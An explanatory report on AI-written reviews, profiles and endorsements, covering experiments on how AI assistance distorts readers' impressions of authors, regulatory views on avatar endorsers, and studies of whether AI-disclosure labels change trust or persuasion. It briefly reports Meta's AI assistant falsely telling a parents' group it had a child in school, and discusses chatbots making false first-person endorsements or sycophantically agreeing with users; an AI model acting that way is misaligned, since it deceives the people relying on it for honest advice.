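In an invented example, a sender would score 70 if readers knew the sender wrote the email and 50 if they knew the sender used AI. A reader who thinks one email in four comes from AI should give 65. In the experiment, people who were told nothing about AI judged senders almost exactly as if the senders had written every word. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

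The emails were imaginary, and the public has seen much more AI text since then. Still, the result supports the step in the argument from wording that is easiest to doubt, because people do seem to assume by default that the sender wrote the words.

### The distortion experiments

The remaining question is how far AI changes what readers believe about an author. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, ran the largest test so far. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, each gave their views on three political propositions. For each one, a writer:

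1. rated their agreement from 0 to 100;
2. listed their reasons as bullet points;
3. wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words;
4. received an AI paragraph that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had based on the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph;
5. edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion;
6. chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 scales without knowing AI was involved. The main comparison left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, so it covers only text that people might have sent.

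The writers edited just 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves.

Readers formed a different impression of the writers from the AI versions than from the writers' own paragraphs. On 100-point scales, the AI versions seemed 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more politically extreme. The odds of readers placing a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as great. AI also made writers seem more alike. Those who seemed unusually lacking in confidence in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points on perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6.

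Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This counts against a possible defence of ghostwriting, that the AI paragraphs showed the writers as they really are and their own clumsy prose had misrepresented them. Self-descriptions are imperfect, but this is the best evidence available that approved AI text can leave readers with false beliefs about its author.

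How much the writer supplied made a large difference.

| What the AI received | Average shift in readers' ratings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Only the 0–100 rating | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Ana's rough notes in Case 2 are similar to the bullet points, and her "five stars" in Case 3 is similar to the rating. A model that receives only a number has to invent the reasons, and writers still left most of those paragraphs unedited. That is more forgivable in politics, where a person can read a reason, agree with it and make it her own, than in a testimonial that says Ana ran a half-marathon when she didn't.

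In a follow-up with 669 people, some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, an effect most writers had said they did not want. The notice did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or how much they liked it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using a separately trained model to choose among several AI drafts cut it by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version less often (48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9%).

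These false impressions can change behaviour. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p at a time and let them send any part of it to a paragraph's author. Readers were told that the author would receive three times the amount sent and could return some. They sent AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average. The gap was 2.49p where AI had most changed how the writer came across and 0.58p where it had changed this least. In a test with nearly 8,000 people, AI paragraphs were also more persuasive, by 1.41 points out of 100, though not when the distortion was small.

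These findings concern political paragraphs by UK adults, written with 2025 AI models. A 30-word review gives a tool less room to change what the writer said, and shoppers can usually read other reviews. The effect on trust may not carry over to other kinds of writing, since Joos and colleagues found no significant average difference in how trustworthy AI-altered LinkedIn posts seemed. For shoppers, the most relevant change is probably in the strength of the opinion, such as when "quite good" becomes "the best shoes I've owned". It matters little to them if Ana sounds better educated than she is.

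### Profiles, where the person is for sale

Wording counts for more when the reader is choosing a person. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with written proposals. It builds a statistical model of that market before language models, when an application that closely fitted the job was a sign of ability, and then simulates a market in which written applications gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

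Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell immediately, and it fell more among experienced employers, who turned to workers' past job records instead.

This is good evidence that readers can learn about a stranger from wording. It also complicates the charge that hidden AI use misleads people, because employers who stop relying on cover letters no longer hold a false belief about the applicant. The harm shifts to able workers who can no longer show their ability in writing. Readers are misled mainly before they adjust, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that ordinary readers of messages had not yet adjusted.

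Online daters have argued about the same problem. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) analyses 2,716 posts and comments about AI from a Reddit dating forum between 2017 and 2025. Using AI to write or edit a profile was one of the main subjects, and some users asked what happens when a person turns out to be unlike their profile on a first date. The posts show what worried people on one forum, but not how often this happens. Meeting in person will correct some false impressions, but only after both people have spent an evening on the date.

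The PNAS study of self-presentations included rental host profiles, but it tested whether readers could recognise AI text, not whether they formed a false idea of the host. A guest renting a whole flat may care little about the host's personality, but for someone renting a spare room in the host's home, the profile is one of the few ways to judge it.

### Can an avatar say that it uses the product?

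The US advertising industry's National Advertising Division (NAD) focuses on who is speaking rather than on the wording. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes an NAD vice president as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". If that is right, a first-person report of using a product is false whenever an avatar gives it as its own, even if the product is good.

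In the NAD's view, a label does not solve this problem. Protzmann, an attorney there, argues that a disclosure can clarify a claim but cannot contradict its main message. If a virtual influencer says "I am human" beside an "AI-generated" notice, the accurate notice does not correct the false claim. She applies the same reasoning to ads that imply an endorsement by a real person when no such person exists. The advertiser should still consider a notice, but must also remove the false claim.

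No court seems to have decided a case like this. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) looks for guidance in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 US Supreme Court case about a television commercial in which shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper that was actually a mock-up. The Court found the undisclosed prop deceptive, even if the cream could really soften sandpaper, because viewers thought they were seeing an actual test. This helps with Case 5, where a synthetic performer speaks the words of real customers. The praise is genuine, but viewers who think they are watching a customer are wrong about what kind of evidence they have.

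A very strict reading is difficult because advertisers have long used fictional characters, such as cartoon cereal mascots, whom nobody takes for real customers. The FTC does not treat an obviously fictional conversation in a supermarket as an endorsement, or an announcer's praise for a pain remedy on the drug company's behalf if the announcer doesn't claim to have taken it. In CommPRO's *Artificial Endorsers* (2019), David Hagenbuch thought that people who saw the virtual influencer Lil Miquela promote Prada probably recognised a corporate message. He still worried about viewers who didn't realise she was digital, because people reasonably expect an endorser to use the product or have special knowledge of it.

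The two positions can be partly reconciled. When a fictional character says "I love these shoes," viewers who know it is fiction are not misled, because they don't believe that a person wore them. The NAD's objection applies when the advertisement as a whole still gives the impression that a real person used the product. A realistic woman describing her month of training probably gives that impression even with a small label, while an obvious cartoon hardly needs one. Some claims are factual whoever makes them. If a cartoon tiger says that the shoes cured his sore heel, viewers may still conclude that the shoes help with sore heels.

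### When an AI system says "I love it"

An avatar plays a character whose lines someone else wrote. An AI system that answers a shopper directly is harder to classify, because it seems to speak for itself. If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer "I love these shoes," the sentence could mean several things.

An AI shopping assistant's first-person endorsement of a pair of shoes could be the shop's own sales message, which would put the assistant in the position of the drug company's announcer. It could also be a loose way of reporting an assessment. If the assistant compared 40 shoes on price, weight and customer ratings and this pair came out on top, then "I recommend these" is true in a useful sense, provided that the shop hadn't told it to favour that brand. As a literal report of pleasure in wearing the shoes, the endorsement is false whether or not AI systems can have preferences, because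 the assistant has never worn them.

Verrill, a law firm, suggested that the FTC's endorsement rules might not reach virtual influencers. The pre-2023 definition of an endorser covered an individual, group or institution, and Verrill noted that an avatar is none of these and has no opinions. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) largely closed that gap by including anything that appears to be an individual. The agency said it meant this phrase to cover virtual influencers, non-existent endorsers and the writers of fake reviews. This emphasis on what the audience believes is sensible here, because whether an AI assistant "really" loves a pair of shoes matters less than whether the customer thinks somebody has tried them.

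In April 2024 the Associated Press reported that Meta's AI assistant had told a private Facebook group for Manhattan mothers that it, too, had a child in the city's schools. When members challenged it, the assistant apologised and said, "I don't have experiences or children." The message wasn't an advertisement, and nobody seems to have intended the false claim, but a parent who read only that first message would have taken it for advice from another parent.

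An AI system may also praise the product it is part of. When a chatbot tells a user "I'm worth the upgrade", it is the speaker, the product and the seller's sales channel. This is closer to the running coach's "about me" page than to a customer review, because the seller is describing itself. It misleads if the user takes the answer for independent advice, which is easy to do when the same chatbot has just given a fair answer about shoes. No regulator seems to have ruled on such a case.

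### Which of the seven cases mislead?

The table assumes that the reader sees no notice about AI, except in Case 6, where the seller is open about it.

| Case | What might a reader wrongly believe? | Would it affect a purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's own review | Nothing | No |
| 2. Polished notes | That Ana chose the words, and perhaps that she is keener than she is | Rarely, unless the tool strengthened her opinion |
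| 3. Expanded "five stars" | That the wet trail, the half-marathon and the healed heel happened | Yes |
| 4. Generated customer | That a customer exists, wore the shoes and loved them | Yes |
| 5. Synthetic performer, real reviews | That the person on screen is a customer | Sometimes |
| 6. Openly artificial character | Nothing, if viewers notice the character is artificial | Only through ordinary persuasion |
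| 7. Coach's profile | That the page shows how she writes and thinks | More for coaching than for shoes |

In Case 2 the ghostwriting argument mostly holds. Shoppers care whether a real runner wore the shoes for a month and liked them, and Ana did. But the distortion experiments weaken the usual defence that Ana read and approved the text, since writers in those experiments approved nearly everything. Her review stays honest if the tool adds no facts and does not make her opinion stronger, and she may have to check this more carefully than most people do.

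Ana, in Case 3, is a real customer who meant the five stars, but a shopper with a sore heel might buy the shoes because her review describes a recovery that never happened. The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool similarly turned as little as a product name into long reviews, with details the user had not supplied. The agency set aside its order against the company in December 2025, but a chatbot may still do this when someone asks for a full review and gives it very little information.

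Case 4 misleads on every point, and sellers rarely invent just one customer. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that when many people independently show that they hold a view, observers can infer that the view is common. Twenty generated customers look like twenty separate experiences, when there are none. So the harm is more than twenty times that of a single false review, because shoppers also get a false idea of how many people like the shoes.

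How much Case 5 misleads viewers depends on the product. Viewers of a shoe advertisement learn something true from the customers' words, and it matters little that the face isn't a customer's. For a skin treatment, the face is part of the evidence, as it was with the acne website's stock photographs. The seller could avoid most of the problem by saying that an AI performer is reading real customers' reviews, which would leave the praise intact.

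If the character in Case 6 looks human and the notice is easy to miss, viewers will take her for a customer, which makes the case the same as Case 4.

The argument from wording is strongest in Case 7. A reader about to pay for six months of coaching may be choosing the coach for the warmth and good sense her page conveys, and might choose differently after learning that AI wrote it. Clients will find out what she is like when they meet her, but perhaps only after they have paid. A reader who only wants the shoes loses little if AI wrote the page, as long as the coach's qualifications and race results are correct.

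## Do readers trust people and brands less when AI use is disclosed?

In most experiments, people trust an author less after learning that AI helped with the writing, although the size of the drop varies widely and several experiments have found none. Researchers usually give everyone the same text and vary only the stated authorship, so any difference in trust, called the trust penalty, comes from the notice and not the prose. The penalty depends on readers being told about AI use or at least suspecting it. Joos and colleagues gave readers no notice or reason for suspicion, and on average AI editing did not reduce their trust in LinkedIn posts.

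### Airbnb hosts with "generated" profiles

The experiment whose text most resembles a seller's profile is also one of the oldest. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed American adults short profiles written by Airbnb hosts and asked them to imagine staying with each host. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the host keeps a clean and safe home, would care about their needs, and would not harm, overcharge or scam them. The host's trust score was the average of these three ratings. The hosts had written every profile themselves, even if participants believed otherwise.

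In the first experiment, half of the 389 participants believed that an AI system had written all ten profiles. They watched a ten-second video of the invented system at work, and every profile carried a reminder. This made no difference to the average score, which was 66.64 in both groups.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. This time, participants trusted hosts less when they suspected AI had written the profile. For the more appealing profiles, each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" was associated with a drop in trust of about 2.5 points. For profiles that people distrusted anyway, the drop was under a point. Suspicion may not have caused all of this, because a reader who finds a host off-putting might suspect AI for that reason.

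To deal with this problem in the third experiment, the researchers picked 15 profiles that earlier raters thought sounded like AI and 15 they thought sounded human, and divided 208 new participants into four groups.

| What participants believed | Trust score, human-sounding profiles | Trust score, AI-sounding profiles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
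| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| AI wrote some, and participants guessed which before rating trust | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

The AI-sounding profiles were rated slightly higher until people believed that AI had written some of them. A label lowered these profiles' ratings by 2.4 points out of 71, or about 3%, compared with the first group's ratings. Suspicion without a label seems to have lowered ratings as well, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses.

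Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. They think readers notice a profile's origin and give it a lot of weight when some profiles are generated and others aren't. When all the profiles have the same origin, it can't help anyone choose between hosts. One participant thought generated profiles were a bit lazy, "Which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about." The coach in Case 7 could face this reaction because some of her rivals write their own pages.

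*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that label experiments usually keep the real source the same, so they can measure the effect of a label but not of actual AI authorship. A false "generated" label might also lower trust in a host's own prose from 2019 more than a true label lowers trust in fluent modern AI text. Later experiments with real AI text have also found a penalty, so it doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the text.

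### Thirteen experiments on admitting to AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found much larger losses of trust when people disclosed using AI in their work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the university article *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less, and investors trusted firms that disclosed it in their advertisements 18% less.

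Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew about the AI, according to a summary from the journal that published the work, *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP, 2025). Algorithm aversion, the general tendency to trust a machine's output less than a person's, was only part of the explanation.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, the sense that somebody's conduct is proper for their role. People expect a teacher to read the essays and a designer to do the designing, so a teacher or designer who admits to using AI seems to be admitting that they didn't do the job themselves. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann investigated what this sense consists of by describing to 130 Americans an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to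 shortlist job applicants. Something about this seemed inappropriate to 76 of the respondents, who wrote that it wasn't common practice, that she was "taking the easy route", and that it was insincere. The questions included definitions that pointed towards these three complaints, so the answers are better evidence of what people mean by them than of how often people would think of them unprompted.

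In a second study, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, which was 15% lower than the other group's 2.81. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If you took one person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time. With only 94 participants, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, but a replication found the same pattern.

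People who saw the disclosure also rated the director's conduct as less typical, and him as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people who see the conduct as less typical then see the director as less committed and authentic, and so trust him less. That order is plausible but unproven, because they randomised the disclosure and only measured the judgements.

Each participant in these studies judged a single person and saw no mix of human and AI work. They could still compare that person with what they assumed others do. Readers assume that most managers write their own dismissal notices, so one who doesn't stands out. This explains the apparent conflict with the first Airbnb experiment, where the site wrote everybody's profile, so AI use revealed nothing about any particular host.

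The losses of 15% to 20% are also several times larger than the 3% for labelled Airbnb profiles, though the scales differ, so the comparison is loose. The likely reason for the gap is that the hosts supposedly used a convenience the site offered, while the professor and the designers handed over work that others relied on them to do. Ana is probably more like the hosts, since nobody expects a shoe review to show a professional's skill.

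### Experiments that found little or no penalty

Some experiments have found no loss of trust. Joos and colleagues contrast the Airbnb result with a larger experiment by Li and Yang (2024), which put an "AI-generated" label on AI-written misinformation and on human-written content. The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found either. Unlike the Airbnb study, this experiment asked people about the content rather than a host. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) also reports a null result, although one might expect people to mind AI use in short personal messages.

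*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers saw AI-labelled texts about a public policy as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it and their worries about online misinformation did not change significantly. The label did no more harm to one-sided advocacy than to a balanced text, which is relevant to testimonials because they are one-sided by nature.

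The result most favourable to disclosure comes from readers who know AI well. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. Each abstract had three versions: the researchers' own, an AI edit of it, and one that AI wrote from the full paper. Half of the readers learned which version they had, and the other half had to guess. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

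| Version of the abstract | Readers who knew the version | Readers who had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| AI-generated | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Trust did not fall for any version. When the informed readers saw all three side by side, they strongly preferred the AI-edited one, which corresponds to Ana's polished notes in Case 2.

The same result may not hold for shoppers, for two reasons. First, every participant had used language models, and most had a doctorate or were working on one. Second, the comparison group had to guess whether AI was involved, and the question itself made them suspicious, to the point that they thought AI involvement likely even in the human-written abstracts. Disclosure resolved their doubt, but it would create doubt in a reader who had none.

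### Advertisements, avatars and reviews

Disclosing AI use can hurt brands as well as people. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) summarises experiments by Brüns and Meißner (2024) in which disclosing generative AI use turned people against a brand, mainly because the brand seemed less authentic. The reaction was worst when AI had fully replaced human work. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated AI-generated advertisements above human-made ones, and disclosure reduced this advantage. An advertiser that labels good AI copy may therefore lose some of its advantage but still do no worse than a rival who hired a copywriter.

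For synthetic performers, the most relevant work is on video. Joos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Navajas Fernández and colleagues in which AI-altered video reduced trust, most strongly when viewers saw it alongside unaltered video. This matches the Replicant Effect, and video is closer to Melanskia's farmhouse than a host's written profile is. Voice may be different, since Wu and colleagues cite a voice-cloning study by Schanke and colleagues (2024) in which disclosure did not always reduce trust, possibly because the clone's usefulness offset the effect of disclosure.

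None of these experiments put a label on a customer's review, but the book reviews that Dibia collected offer related evidence on how readers write when they suspect AI. Reviews that accused a book of being AI-written complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviews did (*d* = 0.90), and more about poor presentation (*d* = 0.78). This doesn't show that suspecting AI made readers more critical, because shallow content may have raised the suspicion in the first place.

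A shopper may also think less of the reviewer but still believe the review. Akpinar and colleagues mention a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change trust in the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. If that holds for reviews, shoppers might think Ana lazy but still believe what she says about the shoes. The coach would be worse off, because her readers are deciding whether to hire her.

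### What makes the penalty larger or smaller

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), a study from Japan, provides the most detailed evidence on how much disclosure changes readers' impressions of an author. Each of its 261 participants read four texts, such as a thank-you letter, a diary entry or a set of instructions, and answered questions about their impressions of the author. They then saw a notice saying that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, with the supposed AI sentences highlighted, and answered the same questions again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, so only the stated percentage changed.

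Trust fell further as AI's stated share of the text rose, and so did ratings of the author's competence, kindness and likability. Of the 103 comments that accused the author of laziness or lack of effort, 77 came from people who had read that AI was responsible for at least half of the text. Of the 183 comments that called the AI use appropriate or harmless, 68% were about texts with a lower share. Some people who saw "0%" wrote that they now thought more highly of the author. Participants answered the same questions again right after learning the AI share, which invites people to change their answers, so the drops may be larger than they would be on a real website.

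Describing the AI as a helper seems to reduce the loss of trust without removing it. Brüns and Meißner found milder reactions to brands that presented AI as an assistant. Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, and trust still fell each time. Readers may lose trust partly because they take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that no person was involved. Researchers gave this explanation in a study of news headlines, where the label made even true, human-written headlines seem less accurate.

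Prajod, Cools and colleagues (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 2026) found that detailed notices of AI use lowered trust and willingness to subscribe among 40 news readers. One-line notices, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", left both about where they were without a notice. The detailed notices described what the AI had done, included an assurance that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred the detailed version. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small drop in either measure from the one-line notices, but its results don't support the idea that more explanation repairs trust.

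In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, promising human review also failed to prevent the loss of trust. The promise may remind readers that the text needed checking without giving them a way to check it. Showing readers evidence might work better. Prajod and colleagues cite a study in which the trust penalty for AI-labelled news articles shrank when readers could see a list of the sources. For a shoe review, the equivalent might be a verified purchase or a photograph of the worn soles.

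The loss of trust also depends on the purpose of the text. In the Japanese study, writers lost the most trust when the text was personal, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. They lost about two points more than writers of descriptive texts, on a scale from −18 to +18. One participant, told that AI had contributed only 10% of an apology, still questioned its sincerity. A product recommendation counts as persuasive writing in the study. Writers of persuasive texts lost about as much trust as writers of descriptive texts, and less perceived competence. That is mildly reassuring for Ana, but a tearful testimonial about recovering from illness is closer to the letter, so its writer may lose more trust.

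Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of authors who used it, and sometimes admired them for it. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller drop in trust among people with positive views of AI. But Ober quotes Reimann as saying that even people who were very familiar with AI lost trust.

### The reward for saying nothing

People who admit that AI wrote for them lose trust that less honest people using the same tool usually keep by saying nothing. Readers can't recognise AI-written text, and Zhu and Molnar found that they credit a sender who doesn't mention AI with writing every word.

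The main thing on the other side is the risk of exposure. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further if someone else reveals the AI use, for example with a detector, than if the person admits it. Schilke calls this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". On trust alone, it then pays to disclose only if:

chance of being caught × cost of exposure > cost of admitting it

The required chance of being caught depends on how much worse exposure is.

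| If exposure costs this many times as much as admission | Disclosure pays if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |

The chance of being caught over a single review is much lower than these figures, because readers and detectors are both unreliable on such short texts. Sellers seem to have concluded that they can leave AI use undisclosed, since almost none of the Meta ads that Resemble AI flagged as fake mentioned AI in their copy.

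A rule that relies on embarrassment will also deter people with little to hide more than it deters the worst offenders. The running coach has a name, clients and a reputation, so being caught could hurt her for years. A seller who has invented a customer can delete that customer and generate another.

This can make labels misleading overall, through what economists call adverse selection. If careful people like Ana label their polished notes and people who invent customers do not, the labels end up mostly on true accounts, and a shopper who avoids labelled reviews will be more likely to rely on fake ones. Schilke and Reimann warn that a disclosure requirement without strong enforcement would put this burden on the people who comply.

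Wu and colleagues mathematically modelled the same choice on a platform such as YouTube, where creators decide whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Viewers mark down content with an AI label, and mark down a creator further if the platform catches undeclared use, which it does only some of the time. In the model, mandatory disclosure is the platform's best policy only when AI content is fairly good and saves a fair amount of money. If the content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI without improving anything. If it is excellent, viewers' distrust of the label discourages good work. Creators as a group lose under the rule, even when the platform gains. These results depend on the model's assumptions, above all that viewers dislike the label, and would change if that dislike faded.

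In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of a system for crediting AI use in social media posts, 11 of 15 creators believed that the effort of crediting AI would make them more credible, and 12 thought the requirement was proportionate. Eight also said that having to give details could discourage them from using AI in future. Viewers were less trusting than the creators expected. One said, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", even when the publisher had volunteered that AI was used.

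Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because readers would no longer take disclosure as a sign of something unusual. The first Airbnb experiment is consistent with that, as is a result from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, where making readers more aware of AI text generation beforehand reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. In an article on the University of Arizona's website, though, Schilke and Reimann say they don't know whether the penalty will fade. For now, they describe a choice between admitting AI use at the risk of a backlash and staying silent at the risk of a worse one later.

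## Does a label protect buyers?

A label can make readers trust a reviewer less without helping them choose a better product. It protects buyers only if they notice it, understand it, find unreliable testimonials less persuasive because of it, and make better choices as a result. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and they know least about whether labels improve buyers' choices.

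### Labels on paid endorsements

There is much more research on the "#ad" or "sponsored" labels used on paid content. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on sponsored content, including product placements, advertorials, branded games and blog mentions. Disclosure helped people recognise the content as advertising and made them more resistant to it. It also made them find the content less credible and think less of its source and the brand.

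Eisend and colleagues distinguish between recognising an advertisement and understanding that it is meant to persuade. People who recognised the advertising remembered the brand better but did not think less of it. Their opinion changed when they understood the intent, perhaps because they then tried to correct for its influence. A label that people notice without thinking about it might therefore just help them remember the brand.

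The evidence on buying is weaker. Eisend and colleagues expected disclosure to lower purchase intentions, but they do not list this among their main results. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's review of 21 studies, *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, found inconclusive results on purchase intentions. It also found that few people noticed the disclosures, but those who did became more alert to persuasion.

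People want these notices but seem unsure how to interpret them. Ugurlayan's *Lessons from NAD on Influencer Marketing and Consumer Trust* describes a February 2025 survey of 3,720 US consumers in which the biggest reason for distrusting influencers was their failure to disclose a relationship with a brand. Yet most respondents were unsure whether "#ad" made an endorsement more or less trustworthy, and only 14.8% said it made one more trustworthy.

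An AI label may help buyers less than "#ad" does. If a reviewer got her shoes free, "#ad" gives readers a reason to suspect flattery. "AI-generated" describes how the text was produced, and readers have to work out whether that affects what she wrote about the shoes.

### Do people notice and remember AI labels?

Many experiments make the label hard to miss, but people who are reading for another purpose often don't take it in. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Some AI images had a label, and some photographs had a credit. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from, and many believed that the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

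In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) also found, in a first study with 101 participants, that people had poor recall of whether a person or an AI had written something. A shopper who buys days after reading a labelled review might remember the praise but not the label.

A more detailed label doesn't necessarily help. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared basic, moderate and very detailed labels on AI-generated social media images. The 105 participants found the more detailed labels more transparent, but engaged with the images just as much whatever the level of detail.

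### What people think the label means

People seem to understand the words used in labels. An earlier study by Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI-made content, and took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. It is harder to work out what AI use implies about the truth of a claim.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 social media users in the US and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI-generated ones, and each set contained six true claims and six false ones. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw "AI-Generated" labels on images, and one of them saw some deliberate labelling mistakes.

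| Type of post | How labels changed people's judgement of the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More often correct |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Less often correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Less often correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

Participants apparently took a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. They were slightly better at rejecting false claims when the AI image had a label (84.9% correctly rejected) than when it did not (82.1%). Overall, people in the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although this difference was only just statistically significant.

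These were news posts, where an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story. In a testimonial, the picture may be part of the claim. A reader who treats the label as a warning will therefore rightly distrust the invented customer in Case 4, but will also wrongly distrust Ana's polished notes in Case 2.

A label can also make false content more believable. The Debrief describes an experiment on science posts, with more than 400 participants, in which disclosing AI authorship sometimes made misinformation more credible and reduced trust in correct information. If the same happened with testimonials, labels would help people who invent claims and hurt people who don't.

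### Do labelled messages persuade less?

The most direct test of whether labels make messages less persuasive uses political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. Everyone then read a message in favour of that policy, written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

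The messages increased support by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but they were about as persuaded as people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less persuasion with the label to 1.96 points more. At the low end of that range, the label would have removed about a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

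Other research has found that labels make a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially if the supposed human was an expert. But how persuasive people think an argument is can differ from how much it changes their minds. Similarly, in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a policy article without reducing support for the policy.

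A label that warns of a specific risk may not do much better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. One banner identified it as AI, and another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Among 2,610 participants, the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

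These results may not apply fully to testimonials. Readers can assess a policy argument whoever wrote it, but a testimonial depends on someone having had the experience. If AI invented the runner, "I ran in these for a month" is no longer evidence about the shoes. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to have a larger effect on more personal, human-sounding writing than on their logical, evidence-based messages. Their label also described the AI as an expert, which could have made the messages more convincing than a bare "AI-generated" notice would. A label will probably weaken an invented customer's story more than a policy argument, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

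### Clicks on labelled advertisements

The behavioural data on advertising mostly concern pictures. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) summarises a laboratory experiment and field test by Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and colleagues. Ads that AI had created from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. When the ads disclosed the use of AI, effectiveness fell by up to 31.5%. That fall is relative to unlabelled human-made ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

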